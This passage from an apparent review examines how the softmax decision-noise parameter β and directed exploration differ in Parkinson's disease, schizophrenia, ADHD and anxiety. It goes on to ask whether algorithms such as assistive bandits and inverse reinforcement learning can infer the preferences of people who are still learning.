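Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that make dopamine, and patients take L-dopa to replace it, so comparing patients on and off medication is another way to test the theory. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 patients to two groups of 34. One group took part soon after a dose and the other just before the next dose was due. Another 35 people of similar age, with nerve damage outside the brain, served as controls. Everyone did the 64-tile task that Giron and colleagues used to study development.

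Patients off medication earned much less than patients on medication or controls. Only 3% of their choices went back to a tile they had already opened, compared with 16% on medication and 26% in controls. Forgetting can't explain this, because the payoffs of opened tiles stayed on the screen. In the fitted model, the average temperature (1/β) did not differ between groups, although it varied more among patients off medication. These patients had a higher uncertainty bonus than either other group, and they generalised less from one tile to its neighbours than controls did.

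As in the study of healthy men, L-dopa was associated with less directed exploration, and neither study found an effect on average β. But in this task an opened tile has almost no remaining uncertainty, so φ mostly measures how strongly a person prefers new tiles. Someone who keeps opening new tiles without using the payoffs would get a high φ, as would someone who values information. Patients off medication hardly adjusted where they searched to the payoff they had just received, so calling their behavior "directed exploration" may overstate how strategic it was.

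Patients in the off group had also taken their last dose only about four hours earlier on average, whereas most studies stop medication overnight. A longer withdrawal might have revealed an effect on β. The short withdrawal matters less for φ, because the groups still differed greatly in earnings.

Apathy, a loss of motivation that affects many people with Parkinson's, has a clearer link with β. In *Impaired value-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease apathy* (2024), Gilmour, Mackenzie and colleagues gave the restless four-armed bandit to 53 patients on their usual medication and 22 healthy people. The table shows the average shares of choices.

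| | Patients with apathy | Patients without apathy | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the arm with the highest payoff | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| Exploitation (highest estimated value) | 62% | 72% | 73% |
| Random exploration | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Directed exploration | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Repeated the last choice | 55% | 65% | 64% |

Patients with apathy had a lower β than patients without it, by 0.02 on average, and more severe apathy went with a lower β (correlation −0.41). If β fell by 0.02 from 0.168, its value in young men who did the same task on placebo, the odds of choosing an option with a ten-point advantage would be 4.4 to 1 instead of 5.4 to 1. Patients with apathy also had a weaker tendency to repeat choices, which makes their behaviour more variable still.

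A shortage of medication is unlikely to explain the difference. The two patient groups took similar amounts of dopamine medication, equivalent to 608 and 673 mg of L-dopa a day, and more dopamine often does not improve apathy. Gilmour and colleagues note that apathy in Parkinson's is also associated with losses of noradrenaline and serotonin. Noradrenaline could therefore contribute to the low β, but this study did not manipulate it.

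Low mood is another possible cause of the low β. The study excluded people with major depression, but patients with apathy still scored 8.5 on a depression scale, against 3.0 for the other patients. Since low mood and apathy overlap, the low β may not be specific to apathy. Disengagement is a less likely cause, because patients with apathy responded as quickly as the others and missed about as few trials.

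### Why a drug effect on β is ambiguous

Besides learning and choice, dopamine affects vigour, which is how quickly and energetically an animal acts. According to one theory, background dopamine tracks the average rate of reward. When rewards are frequent, delay means missing more of them, so high dopamine should make people hurry. In the diffusion model, hurrying brings the decision thresholds closer together, which lowers β even if the person values the options as before.

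Response times did not differ noticeably in the L-dopa experiment or between the patient groups, and the high-dopamine mice pressed at about the same rate as normal mice, so hurry alone can't easily explain those results. But average times can also stay similar because two changes cancel out, for example if a drug raises both sensitivity to value and the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing. Separating these changes requires fitting choices and response times together. When Pedersen and colleagues did this with ADHD patients on stimulants, which raise both dopamine and noradrenaline, most of the implied rise in β came from sensitivity, although the estimate was uncertain.

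Effort also affects choices in animal experiments. *Putting desire on a budget* describes many studies in which raising dopamine made animals work harder for rewards, and notes that the animals may have minded the effort less rather than wanted the reward more. A mouse that minds effort less has less reason to avoid a lever that requires more presses. A model that leaves out effort would fit this mouse's choices with a low β, even if the mouse consistently followed its own preferences. The version of the mouse experiment with fixed levers is evidence against a general indifference to effort, but it had only six mice in each group.

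Varying several features of a task can narrow down what a drug changes. In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) gave people 40 mg of propranolol, 400 mg of amisulpride or a placebo before a foraging game. They separately varied the size of the rewards, how fast they shrank and the travel time to a new source. A drug that made people care less about time should mainly weaken the effect of travel time on their decision to leave a source, while one that made choices noisier should weaken the effects of all three features.

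## Is decision noise raised in schizophrenia, ADHD and anxiety?

Decision noise is probably a little higher on average in people with schizophrenia or another psychotic illness than in people without one. Small studies suggest the same for ADHD, but differences in learning or attention could explain their results. Studies of anxiety don't consistently find higher or lower noise. β can't yet serve as a marker of any of these conditions because the differences are small, similar ones occur in several diagnoses, and a fitted β gives little information about an individual.

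### What a marker would have to do

A computational marker is a fitted parameter that helps clinicians recognise a condition or choose a treatment. For β to be a marker of schizophrenia, its average value would have to differ between patients and healthy people. To help with diagnosis, the difference would also have to be specific to schizophrenia and large enough to predict something about a single person. A measure can meet one of these requirements but not another. Body temperature, for example, is raised in people with flu, but also in people with many other infections.

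Researchers usually report a group difference as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The table shows how well β would distinguish individuals in the two groups at different values of d, if β follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in both. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning individuals to groups using a cut-off halfway between the averages.

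| d | Chance that a random patient has a lower β than a random control | People the cut-off puts in the right group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 66% |
| 1.7 | 89% | 80% |

Screening is harder still, because most people screened don't have the condition. Suppose 3 in 100 people have a psychotic illness. With a d of 0.3, fewer than 4 in 100 of the people below the cut-off would have it. Even with a d of 1.7, only 11 in 100 would.

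### Early psychosis

In *Beyond reward learning deficits*, Chen, Knep and colleagues (2025) tested 75 people with early psychosis and 68 controls on a restless three-armed bandit. Nearly half of the patients had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, and most of the others had bipolar disorder or depression with psychotic features. Everyone made 200 choices in a brain scanner, and most returned about three weeks later to make 300 more.

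The patients earned about as much as the controls, but they chose the best arm less often and switched more, even after a reward. A hidden Markov model labelled 37% of their choices in the first session as exploration, compared with 27% for controls. Patients were more likely to leave an arm they had been exploiting (p = 0.005) but not significantly slower to settle on one (p = 0.405). Chen and colleagues conclude that the patients could learn which arm was good but did not stay with it.

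This instability isn't clearly different from decision noise. In the hidden Markov model, someone who is exploiting an arm chooses it every time, so even one slip to another arm counts as exploration. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, lowering β increased the amount of exploration the model detected. Among the patients, the rate of leaving exploitation correlated with β at −0.73.

Chen and colleagues estimated β in a model with a Kalman filter, an uncertainty bonus φ and a perseveration term. β was lower in patients, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053, or a d of about 0.33 calculated from the test statistic). The difference in φ was clearer (p = 0.008, or a d of about 0.45), with patients more drawn to uncertain arms. Chen and colleagues call this "uncertainty intolerance", although other researchers would call the same parameter directed exploration. A plain softmax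 model would treat many of these choices as noise, and would probably show a larger group difference in β. As in the L-dopa study, the model had no free learning rate, so β or φ could also reflect a difference in learning speed.

Other patients seem instead to strongly avoid uncertain options. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Waltz and others that found this in a subgroup of people with schizophrenia. The subgroup also had poorer working memory and lower IQ.

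### Could medication explain it?

Most antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors, and a drug that does this lowered β in rats. The patients in Chen and colleagues' study took an average antipsychotic dose equivalent to 561 mg of chlorpromazine, but doses varied very widely. Medication could therefore account for some of the group difference.

Antipsychotic medication can't easily account for all of the rise in decision noise in schizophrenia. Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2014), in *Striatal dysfunction during reversal learning in unmedicated schizophrenia patients*, tested 24 patients who were taking no antipsychotics and 24 controls on a 200-trial reversal task. Rewards had less influence on the patients' choices, which is equivalent to a lower β in this model, and the patients also had a separate tendency to switch. *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*, a 2013 review,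 describes similar problems with flexible learning in medication-free patients in their first episode of illness, which lasted for at least six years and did not depend on general IQ.

However, the unmedicated patients also show how a badly fitting model can make a group difference hard to interpret. In *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* (Katthagen, Fromm and colleagues, 2022), the best model described 22 of the 24 controls but only 13 of the 24 patients. Reward sensitivity was lower than in controls only among the patients whom the model fitted poorly. Their fitted sensitivity would be low whether they chose almost at random, in which case no learning model would fit them well, or followed a strategy that the model left out.

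### Expecting too much change

One such strategy follows from believing that the better option changes often. Suppose one of two options pays out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these rates sometimes swap. A participant works out the probability that her current option is the better one, and always picks whichever seems better.

If a participant expects the better option to swap on 5% of trials, a long run of wins leaves her 93% sure that her option is the better one. One loss lowers this to 75%, so she stays. If she expects a swap on 30% of trials, the same run leaves her only 65% sure, and one loss lowers this to 43%, so she switches. Her choices follow her beliefs exactly in both cases, but a delta rule with a modest learning rate can fit the second pattern only with a low β.

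*Overestimating Environmental Volatility Increases Switching Behavior* (Deserno, Boehme and colleagues, 2018) compared 46 medicated patients with schizophrenia to 43 controls, and attributed the patients' extra switching to a belief that the task was more changeable than it was. Katthagen and colleagues list a later study by the same first author, with 70 patients and 64 controls, which also found that patients started with a higher estimate of how changeable the task was. In the study with the unmedicated group, patients overestimated how often the options swapped, so even the 13 patients whose choices the model fitted well can't be assumed to share the controls' beliefs.

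But results differ between tasks. In a study of 94 patients by Nassar and others, which Katthagen and colleagues also review, participants inferred the position of a hidden helicopter. A model in which patients expected frequent changes did not explain their behaviour any better. Adams and others (2018) had people estimate which of two jars a series of beads came from. The 79 patients with schizophrenia or delusions changed their estimates more after contradictory evidence and answered more noisily. Patients with a higher IQ had less noise.

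### The working-memory explanation

In 2014 Anne Collins and others studied the source of learning problems in schizophrenia using the picture task, in which people learn the right button for each of several pictures. They tested 49 people with schizophrenia and 36 controls, in blocks of two to six pictures. The patients learned less well than the controls. In the fitted model, a smaller and less reliable working memory accounted for the whole deficit, and the slower, incremental learning process was intact.

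Forgetting can show up as decision noise in the usual bandit model. Given the 2014 result, a raised noise estimate in schizophrenia is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also measures memory.

The conclusion that incremental learning is intact now looks less secure, because the later study that fitted choices and response times together found a lower learning rate in patients, even in data where fitting choices alone had shown no difference. Working memory can still explain part of the deficit, but probably not all of it.

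*Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies* extended the comparison to other diagnoses by recording brain activity during a learning task in 67 people with schizophrenia, 54 with major depression, 47 with bipolar disorder and 87 controls. All three patient groups learned less well than the controls. The schizophrenia group had weaker brain signals of working memory. In depression, a history of reward increased the use of working memory less than usual, and in bipolar disorder both memory and incremental learning were impaired. If these patterns hold up in new samples, they would be better candidates than β for markers specific to each diagnosis, because β could fall in all three groups for different reasons. The schizophrenia and control groups are the same size as those in the response-time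 study, so the two papers may share participants.

### ADHD

The best-known ADHD result comes from Hauser and others (2014), who gave a reversal task to 20 adolescents with ADHD and 20 without. The ADHD group had a lower β. Their choices were also described better by a simple reinforcement learning model than by one that tracks how changeable the task is. The groups may have differed in how they learned as well as in how they chose, and a difference in learning can also lower the fitted β. A study with 20 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.9, so a significant result from such a small study is likely to overstate the true difference.

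Lapses are also a particular concern in ADHD, because occasional random presses can halve the fitted β of an otherwise consistent chooser if the model has no lapse rate. Adolescents with ADHD could therefore seem much noisier than others even if they chose just as consistently when they were paying attention.

The evidence on stimulants is just as limited. Pedersen and colleagues tested 17 adults with ADHD and found a higher implied β on medication than off it, though the estimate was uncertain. The study had no group without ADHD, so it can't show whether the drug brought β closer to normal.

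### Anxiety and depression together

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 articles covering 3,085 people, of whom 1,242 had a mood or anxiety disorder. Its two analyses of the data gave different results for β.

The conventional analysis compared the published parameters. In the 19 articles that reported β or its inverse, patients' β was 0.215 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.077 to 0.354). But the articles used different tasks and models, so their βs may not have measured the same thing.

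To make participants' parameters comparable, Pike and Robinson used each participant's fitted parameters to simulate choices on five new tasks, then fitted one common set of models to all the simulated choices. They averaged each parameter across the models, giving more weight to models that fitted better. In this analysis, the difference in β shrank to 0.003 standard deviations, but patients had a higher learning rate after punishments, by 0.107 standard deviations.

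The reported interval for β is only 0.002 to 0.004 because it is based on a huge number of simulated choices. With 3,085 real people, the margin of error can't be much smaller than ±0.07. The method also assumes that participants would use the same parameters on a new task. This is doubtful for β, since the same people can have a β of 3 in one task and 10.5 in another. Pike and Robinson acknowledge this problem and found that their method recovered differences in sensitivity less well than differences in learning. The association with β was also larger when they controlled for study quality.

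The conventional result may also be misleading, because if patients learn faster from punishments and a model has only one learning rate, the extra reactions to losses can lower the fitted β. Together, the two analyses are compatible with a small reduction in β or none. Both pool depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions, so neither shows the effect of anxiety alone.

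### Anxiety by itself

Studies that measured anxiety separately have found different effects. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, tested 427 people online during the first wave of COVID-19. On each trial, participants chose one of three columns of images. The column containing the target image paid out on most trials. In one version of the task, a message announced every change of target. In the other, the target changed without warning every 20 to 30 trials.

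People who felt more anxious at the time learned less well when changes came without warning, but not when the changes were announced. If anxiety only made choices noisier, it should have lowered performance in both versions. However, the announced version was easier and always came first, which could also explain the difference.

After people had learned the target, they abandoned it after 34% of misleading losses on average. This rose by about 5 percentage points for each unit of the anxiety score. A hidden Markov model predicted choices better than the reinforcement learning models, and its parameter for how often people expected the target to change partly accounted for the link between anxiety and errors. The anxious participants therefore seem to have expected the target to change too often, like the second participant in the example above.

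Depression scores did not significantly predict these errors, with an estimated rise of about 2 points per unit. The 95% interval for this estimate overlaps with the one for anxiety, so Guitart-Masip and colleagues' data don't establish that the two scores differ in their relationship to errors.

In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) gave people two options. One paid out more often but sometimes played a scream combined with a high-pitched noise, while the other never did. People who felt more anxious during the task avoided the option with the scream more, even though this cost them money. In the fitted model, these people weighted punishments more heavily relative to rewards. The result appeared in a sample of about 370 people and again in a second sample of about 630.

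Fitting this behaviour with a single β for money would give misleading estimates. Suppose the unpleasant option pays out 60% of the time and plays the sound 30% of the time, while the safe option pays out 40% of the time. Two people have the same reward sensitivity, 5, but punishment sensitivities of 1 and 3. The log-odds of choosing the unpleasant option are 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 for the first and 5 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1 for the second, so they choose it 67% and 52% of the time. A researcher who ignored the sound would estimate their βs as 3.5 and 0.5. The second person's choices would look almost random, although she weighs money as the first does and only dislikes the sound more.

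Anxiety was associated with less decision noise in at least one large study. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) tested 985 people in total on bandit tasks and separated several kinds of exploration. People prone to physical symptoms of anxiety chose uncertain options less often, and their choices were also less random. They might therefore have a higher β than other people, the opposite of what we would expect if anxiety generally raised decision noise.

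### The same difference in many diagnoses

A lower β also occurs in conditions that have little in common with psychosis, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, learned values influenced patients' choices in a reversal task less than they influenced healthy people's. This was true of patients on and off serotonin medication, so the drugs alone can't explain it. The patients also had a weaker tendency to repeat choices, even though the disorder is known for repetitive behaviour.

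Autistic adults switch between options more often than other adults, with a d of 0.32 across the studies combined in *Choice behavior in autistic adults*. This d measures switching rather than a fitted β, but a softmax model often fits frequent switching with a low β. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, a 2022 review, describes a learning task on which people with schizophrenia performed much like people with bipolar disorder and psychotic features. Their shared psychosis may explain the similarity.

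Some researchers would reply that a marker needn't follow diagnostic categories. Chen and colleagues grouped patients and controls by β, φ and three cognitive tests, and found what they call three subtypes: one with good scores throughout, one drawn to uncertainty, and one with noisy choices and poor cognition. Patients in the noisy group had more severe negative symptoms, such as low motivation and reduced emotional expression, than patients in the first group. Antipsychotic use did not differ between the groups.

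The groups aren't sharply separated. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, was 0.24 out of a maximum of 1, and researchers usually take values below about 0.25 to mean no substantial clusters. Each group also contained both patients and controls. The noisy group may be one end of a continuous range of ability.

### Effort, ability and symptoms

Patients might also choose more noisily because they try less hard, but this seems unlikely to be the main cause in Chen and colleagues' study. Everyone had to beat chance in a practice round, and patients then completed about as many trials and earned about as much as controls. Their responses were slightly, but not significantly, slower.

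General ability is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues argue that β measures something separate from ordinary cognitive tests, because it dominated one component in a statistical analysis of all five measures. But β also contributed to the largest component, along with processing speed, verbal memory and reasoning. The reported loadings imply that this general component accounts for about a third of the variation in β, and the more specific one for nearly 60%. So β measures more than general ability, but differences in ability could still produce a good part of a small group difference in β.

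The link with symptoms is weak in community samples. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reports correlations of about 0.1 at most between symptoms and the parameters of its five tasks. The significant preregistered correlations were for reward sensitivity, not for the bandit's β. Lower mood and more anxiety were associated with lower reward sensitivity in the mental-effort task (−0.098), but a standard depression questionnaire showed no significant link. Less motivation and interest were associated with lower sensitivity in the dot-judgement task (−0.101), where fitting recovered that parameter poorly. None of the exploratory correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

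Community samples may include too few people with severe symptoms to show strong correlations, as Pike and colleagues suggest, but studies of patients haven't found much stronger effects. The conventional analysis of mood and anxiety disorders found a d of 0.215, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.11 between β and diagnosis if the groups are equal in size. Correcting for measurement error doesn't produce a strong correlation either. If the parameter has a reliability of 0.43 and the questionnaire 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true one of only 0.16.

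The most promising correlation is among the 74 patients with psychosis in Chen and colleagues' study. Their β correlated negatively with the severity of negative symptoms (−0.39) and positively with functioning at work, school or home (0.37). No other type of symptom was significantly related to β. With this sample size, the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.18 to −0.57. It is similar to the correlation between β and apathy in Parkinson's disease (−0.41), which raises the possibility that β reflects a loss of motivation in both conditions. Symptoms were rated only around the time of the first session, so the study can't establish whether a patient's β predicts how their symptoms will develop.

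## Can preferences be inferred from people who are still learning?

An algorithm can infer what someone values while she is still finding out, but only if it has a roughly correct model of how she learns. Without one, it treats her current beliefs about the options as their true values. Several algorithms now include a model of learning, but researchers have tested them only on simulated learners. The methods researchers have applied to real people's choices assume those people already knew how good each option was.

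### Mistaking beliefs for values

In a laboratory task, the researcher records every reward, but a preference learner usually has only the choices. A film service, for example, has data on which films a viewer picks but not on how much she enjoys them.

In one example, a participant with an α of 0.1, a β of 10 and starting values of zero chooses between two arms that pay out on 80% and 20% of plays. If every play of an arm returned its average reward, the arm's learned value after n plays would be its payout rate times 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

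| Plays of each arm | Her values | Difference | Probability of choosing the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 and 0.04 | 0.114 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.33 and 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.70 and 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.995 |
| No limit | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

Consider a learner with a β of 10 who chooses between two arms whose true values differ by 0.6. After she has played each arm twice, her log-odds of choosing the better one are 1.14. An observer who knows her β can divide 1.14 by 10 to get 0.114, which is an accurate estimate of the difference she believes there is. But an observer who assumes that she already knows the arms' values will report 0.114 as the true difference. Observing a thousand people at the same stage would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. After twenty plays of each arm, most of the error is gone.

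An individual learner's choices can also mislead an observer about which arm is better. After one play of each arm, there is a 4% chance that the better arm has lost and the worse one has won. In that case, the learner chooses the worse arm 73% of the time.

An observer who knows that a person is still learning, and how fast, can correct the estimate. With a learning rate α of 0.1, two plays close 19% of the distance to the true values, so the estimated difference of 0.114 is divided by 0.19 to give 0.6. If the observer instead assumes an α of 0.2, the result is 0.32. An assumed α of 0.05 gives 1.17, which is impossible because two payout rates can't differ by more than 1. Learning rates hardly transfer between tasks, so an α measured in another task isn't a safe substitute.

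### The assistive bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that tries to help a person who is still learning. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot plays that arm or a different one, and the person sees the payoff. The robot sees only her suggestions.

If the person already knows the best arm and makes mistakes at a constant rate, the robot can simply play the arm she has suggested most often. Its expected total loss then stays finite however long the game lasts.

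The same strategy can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose one arm always pays a known amount, the other is unfamiliar but better on average, and she always suggests the arm that has looked best so far. If the unfamiliar arm starts badly, she suggests the known one and the robot plays it. She then learns nothing more about the unfamiliar arm, so both may continue with the worse arm forever. Chan and colleagues proved that this happens with probability above zero.

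A robot can avoid the trap by sometimes playing each arm on its own initiative, less often over time, and otherwise playing the arm she has suggested most often. This works in the long run if she is always most likely to suggest the arm with the best average payoff so far. She meets that condition if she applies softmax to plain averages. The delta rule with a constant α gives recent payoffs more weight, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

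A better learner isn't always easier to help. Someone who repeats an arm after every win and switches after every loss does poorly alone, but a robot taking their suggestions can infer from each one whether the last play won, and so play as well as if it had seen the payoffs itself.

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated learners who played four arms for 50 rounds. The table compares a robot that has the correct model of the learner with one that assumes she knows the best arm and occasionally chooses another by mistake. The second column shows how many times more probable the true payout rates were under the correct model than under the other after five choices, calculated from the reported log densities. The last two columns show how the robot's help changed total winnings.

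| Simulated learner | Advantage of the correct model | Winnings, correct model | Winnings, assumed to know the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.1 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.3 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.3 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Uncertainty bonus with softmax noise | 1.4 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planner | 2.1 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, the wrong model left the true payout rates less probable than they were before any choices. The planner lost a little even with the correct model, because the robot's training was only approximate.

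The softmax learner is the exception in the last column, because ignoring learning halved the benefit of the robot's help but did not make the help harmful. It is also the only one of the five learners that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour, so the mistake could do less damage with real people than most of the table suggests. Using the wrong model of learning can also do harm. The ε-greedy learner lost 2.18 points when it was helped by a robot trained to help a Thompson sampler.

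*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the problem to people who dislike variable payoffs and lets the robot observe how much each arm's payoffs vary.

### What exploration gives away

A learner gives up on a terrible arm sooner than on a mediocre one, so her choices can be used to infer how bad each arm is, which is impossible with someone who always chooses the best arm. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, used this pattern to estimate the average reward of each arm from a single learner's choices.

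One of the strategies they studied plays all the arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its average falls far enough below the best. With two arms, T rounds in total and n plays of each so far, the required shortfall is

2√(2 ln T / n)

An observer who knows this rule can estimate the difference in value from the number of plays before the learner drops an arm. If T is 1,000, the estimate is 0.60 when she drops it after 154 plays and 0.43 when she drops it after 300.

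The observer must also know the best arm's reward; otherwise, it can estimate only differences in reward. If it doesn't know the constant in the rule, it can still work out that one arm is, for example, twice as far below the best as another. In the worst case, the error in estimating an arm can't shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that arm. A learner who quickly settles on the best arm therefore earns more reward, but tries the other arms too rarely for the observer to estimate them as accurately.

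Guo and colleagues checked their estimates in simulations and on battery-charging data, where an algorithm chose which charging method to try next. They did not test people, and they leave open how to handle learners who choose at random, as people do.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes a weaker assumption, that the learner's average loss per choice eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can then find her best option but, in general, nothing more. If she picks the same film every time, she may love it and dislike the rest, or she may like them all equally. This is consistent with the more hopeful result, where the observer knew the learner's exact rule. Guo and colleagues themselves give an example of a successful learner who reveals only her favourite option. She explores at random for a fixed time, whatever the payoffs, and then commits to one option.

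Preferences are easier to infer if the learner uses softmax with a known β and her estimates approach the true values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer can then estimate her preferences by taking the logarithm of each option's share of past choices and dividing it by β. The average error of this method shrinks towards zero, provided that no option is chosen too rarely.

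Early choices can distort the estimate for a long time, though. Suppose the participant in the first example makes 10 choices at the two-play stage and 990 with full knowledge. The better arm's overall share is then 99.5%, which gives an estimated difference of 0.53 instead of 0.60.

The proof also assumes that her total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. A delta rule with a constant α can meet this condition if each arm always pays the same amount, but not if payoffs are random. With an α of 0.1, the estimated value of an arm that pays out 80% of the time keeps varying around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Whether the result extends to random payoffs is still an open question.

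Another line of work infers rewards from how behaviour changes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's parameters after every update and looks for the reward that explains each change. This suits computer programs but not people, whose parameters nobody can read. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the situations and actions, but it assumes that the learner's updates are small and that the observer knows their size.

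### Recovering beliefs instead

An observer can also aim for the learner's current beliefs, which are what drive her choices. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, show how to do this for learners whose choices depend on both estimated value and uncertainty. In their model, the probability of choosing arm k is

P(k) = v([Q(k) − h] / S(k))

where v is an S-shaped curve, S(k) is her uncertainty about the arm, and h is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Running the curve backwards turns each probability into a score z(k), and the difference in her estimates is

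Q(A) − Q(B) = S(A)z(A) − S(B)z(B)

Suppose v is the cumulative normal curve and she chooses A 76% of the time. If S is 0.1 for both arms, she believes the arms differ by 0.14. If S is 0.3, the same choices imply that she believes they differ by 0.42. The observer can calculate S from the number of plays only if it knows how uncertain she was at the start and how noisy the payoffs are.

The method becomes unreliable once the learner settles on one arm. In the first example, a difference of 0.53 gives a choice probability of 0.995 and a difference of 0.60 gives 0.998, so a tiny error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the inferred belief. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring, and these become rarer as she learns.

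The method was tested on simulated learners, partly with batches of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the learner's behaviour did not change. Human participants usually make far fewer choices and can learn from each one, so an observer would have to estimate a changing choice probability from single choices. This requires further assumptions about how the probability changes.

Beliefs can be wrong because of forgetting as well as inexperience. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, modelled people who choose by softmax but whose memories fade. In simulations of a maze task, their algorithm estimated a user's rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps. Such estimates could help an assistant decide whether someone needs a reminder or direct advice. However, the algorithm was given a model of the maze and the form of the forgetting, and no human users took part.

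### What response times could add

Response times could help with the rounds in which choices provide little information, because in the diffusion model decisions keep getting faster as the believed difference between the arms grows, even when choices hardly change. If the participant in the first example has a sensitivity of 5 and a threshold separation of 2, which multiply to give a β of 10, her average decision time is 0.90 seconds when she believes the arms differ by 0.114, 0.38 seconds at 0.53 and 0.33 seconds at 0.60.

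An observer who saw 100 choices could not reliably tell the last two beliefs apart, because the expected number of errors is 0.5 under one and 0.25 under the other. But the average of 100 decision times is uncertain by only about 0.02 seconds, so a difference of 0.04 seconds would be just detectable.

This calculation assumes that the observer already knows her sensitivity, threshold separation and non-decision time. People also get faster with practice for reasons unrelated to value, and an observer could mistake that for a growing preference. Response times also don't solve the original problem, because after two plays of each arm the observer could use them only to confirm that she sees a difference of 0.114, not to find the true difference.

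### Methods used on real choices

Economists have inferred preferences from real behaviour for decades with dynamic discrete choice models, in which each choice affects the options available later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that these models and the softmax version of inverse reinforcement learning are closely related and give the same choice probabilities. Economists interpret the randomness differently, assuming that the person always chooses the best option, for reasons that the researcher only partly observes.

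The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. So a method without a model of learning can be useful, perhaps because many travellers know their local roads well. But if a driver had never tried the faster road, we would conclude from such a method that the driver dislikes it.

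van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, work out what records of situations and actions can reveal under the softmax assumption. The logarithm of each choice probability can stand in for the unknown reward when a researcher compares the long-run value of different ways of behaving. The reward itself remains ambiguous. One can add a bonus to every action in a situation, subtract the discounted bonus expected in the next one, and predict exactly the same behaviour.

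Researchers remove this ambiguity with a convention, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. They also have to supply the discount rate for future rewards and fix the temperature, since they can't distinguish its effect on choices from that of the reward scale. In the first example, the logarithms after two plays are −0.28 and −1.42. Their difference, 1.14, is β times what the participant believes at that point. The theory also assumes that people behave the same way whenever they are in the same situation, which is true of a learner only if the description of the situation includes what she has experienced so far.

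Xu and Ji's measurement model estimates a separate β for each player and a single set of action values for all players. It needs the rules of the game and records of each player's moves. An earlier model had to solve the whole task again for every candidate β, which is practical only for small puzzles. Xu and Ji avoid this by sharing the action values between players and putting them on a common scale. In simulated games of peg solitaire, their model recovered β more accurately and much faster than the earlier one.

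They also applied it to real logs from AQUALAB, an educational science game. Players with a higher β earned more reward, completed more tasks and played more efficiently. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because β measures how consistently a player chooses moves to which the model assigns high value.

Because the model uses the same action values for everyone, a beginner's ignorance can lower its estimate of her β. If the model used the true difference of 0.6 for the participant in the first example, it would estimate her β at 1.9 after two plays of each arm and 8.8 after twenty, although her real β is 10 throughout. A teacher who saw the increase might think the participant had become better at acting on what she knew, when she had only learned which arm was better.
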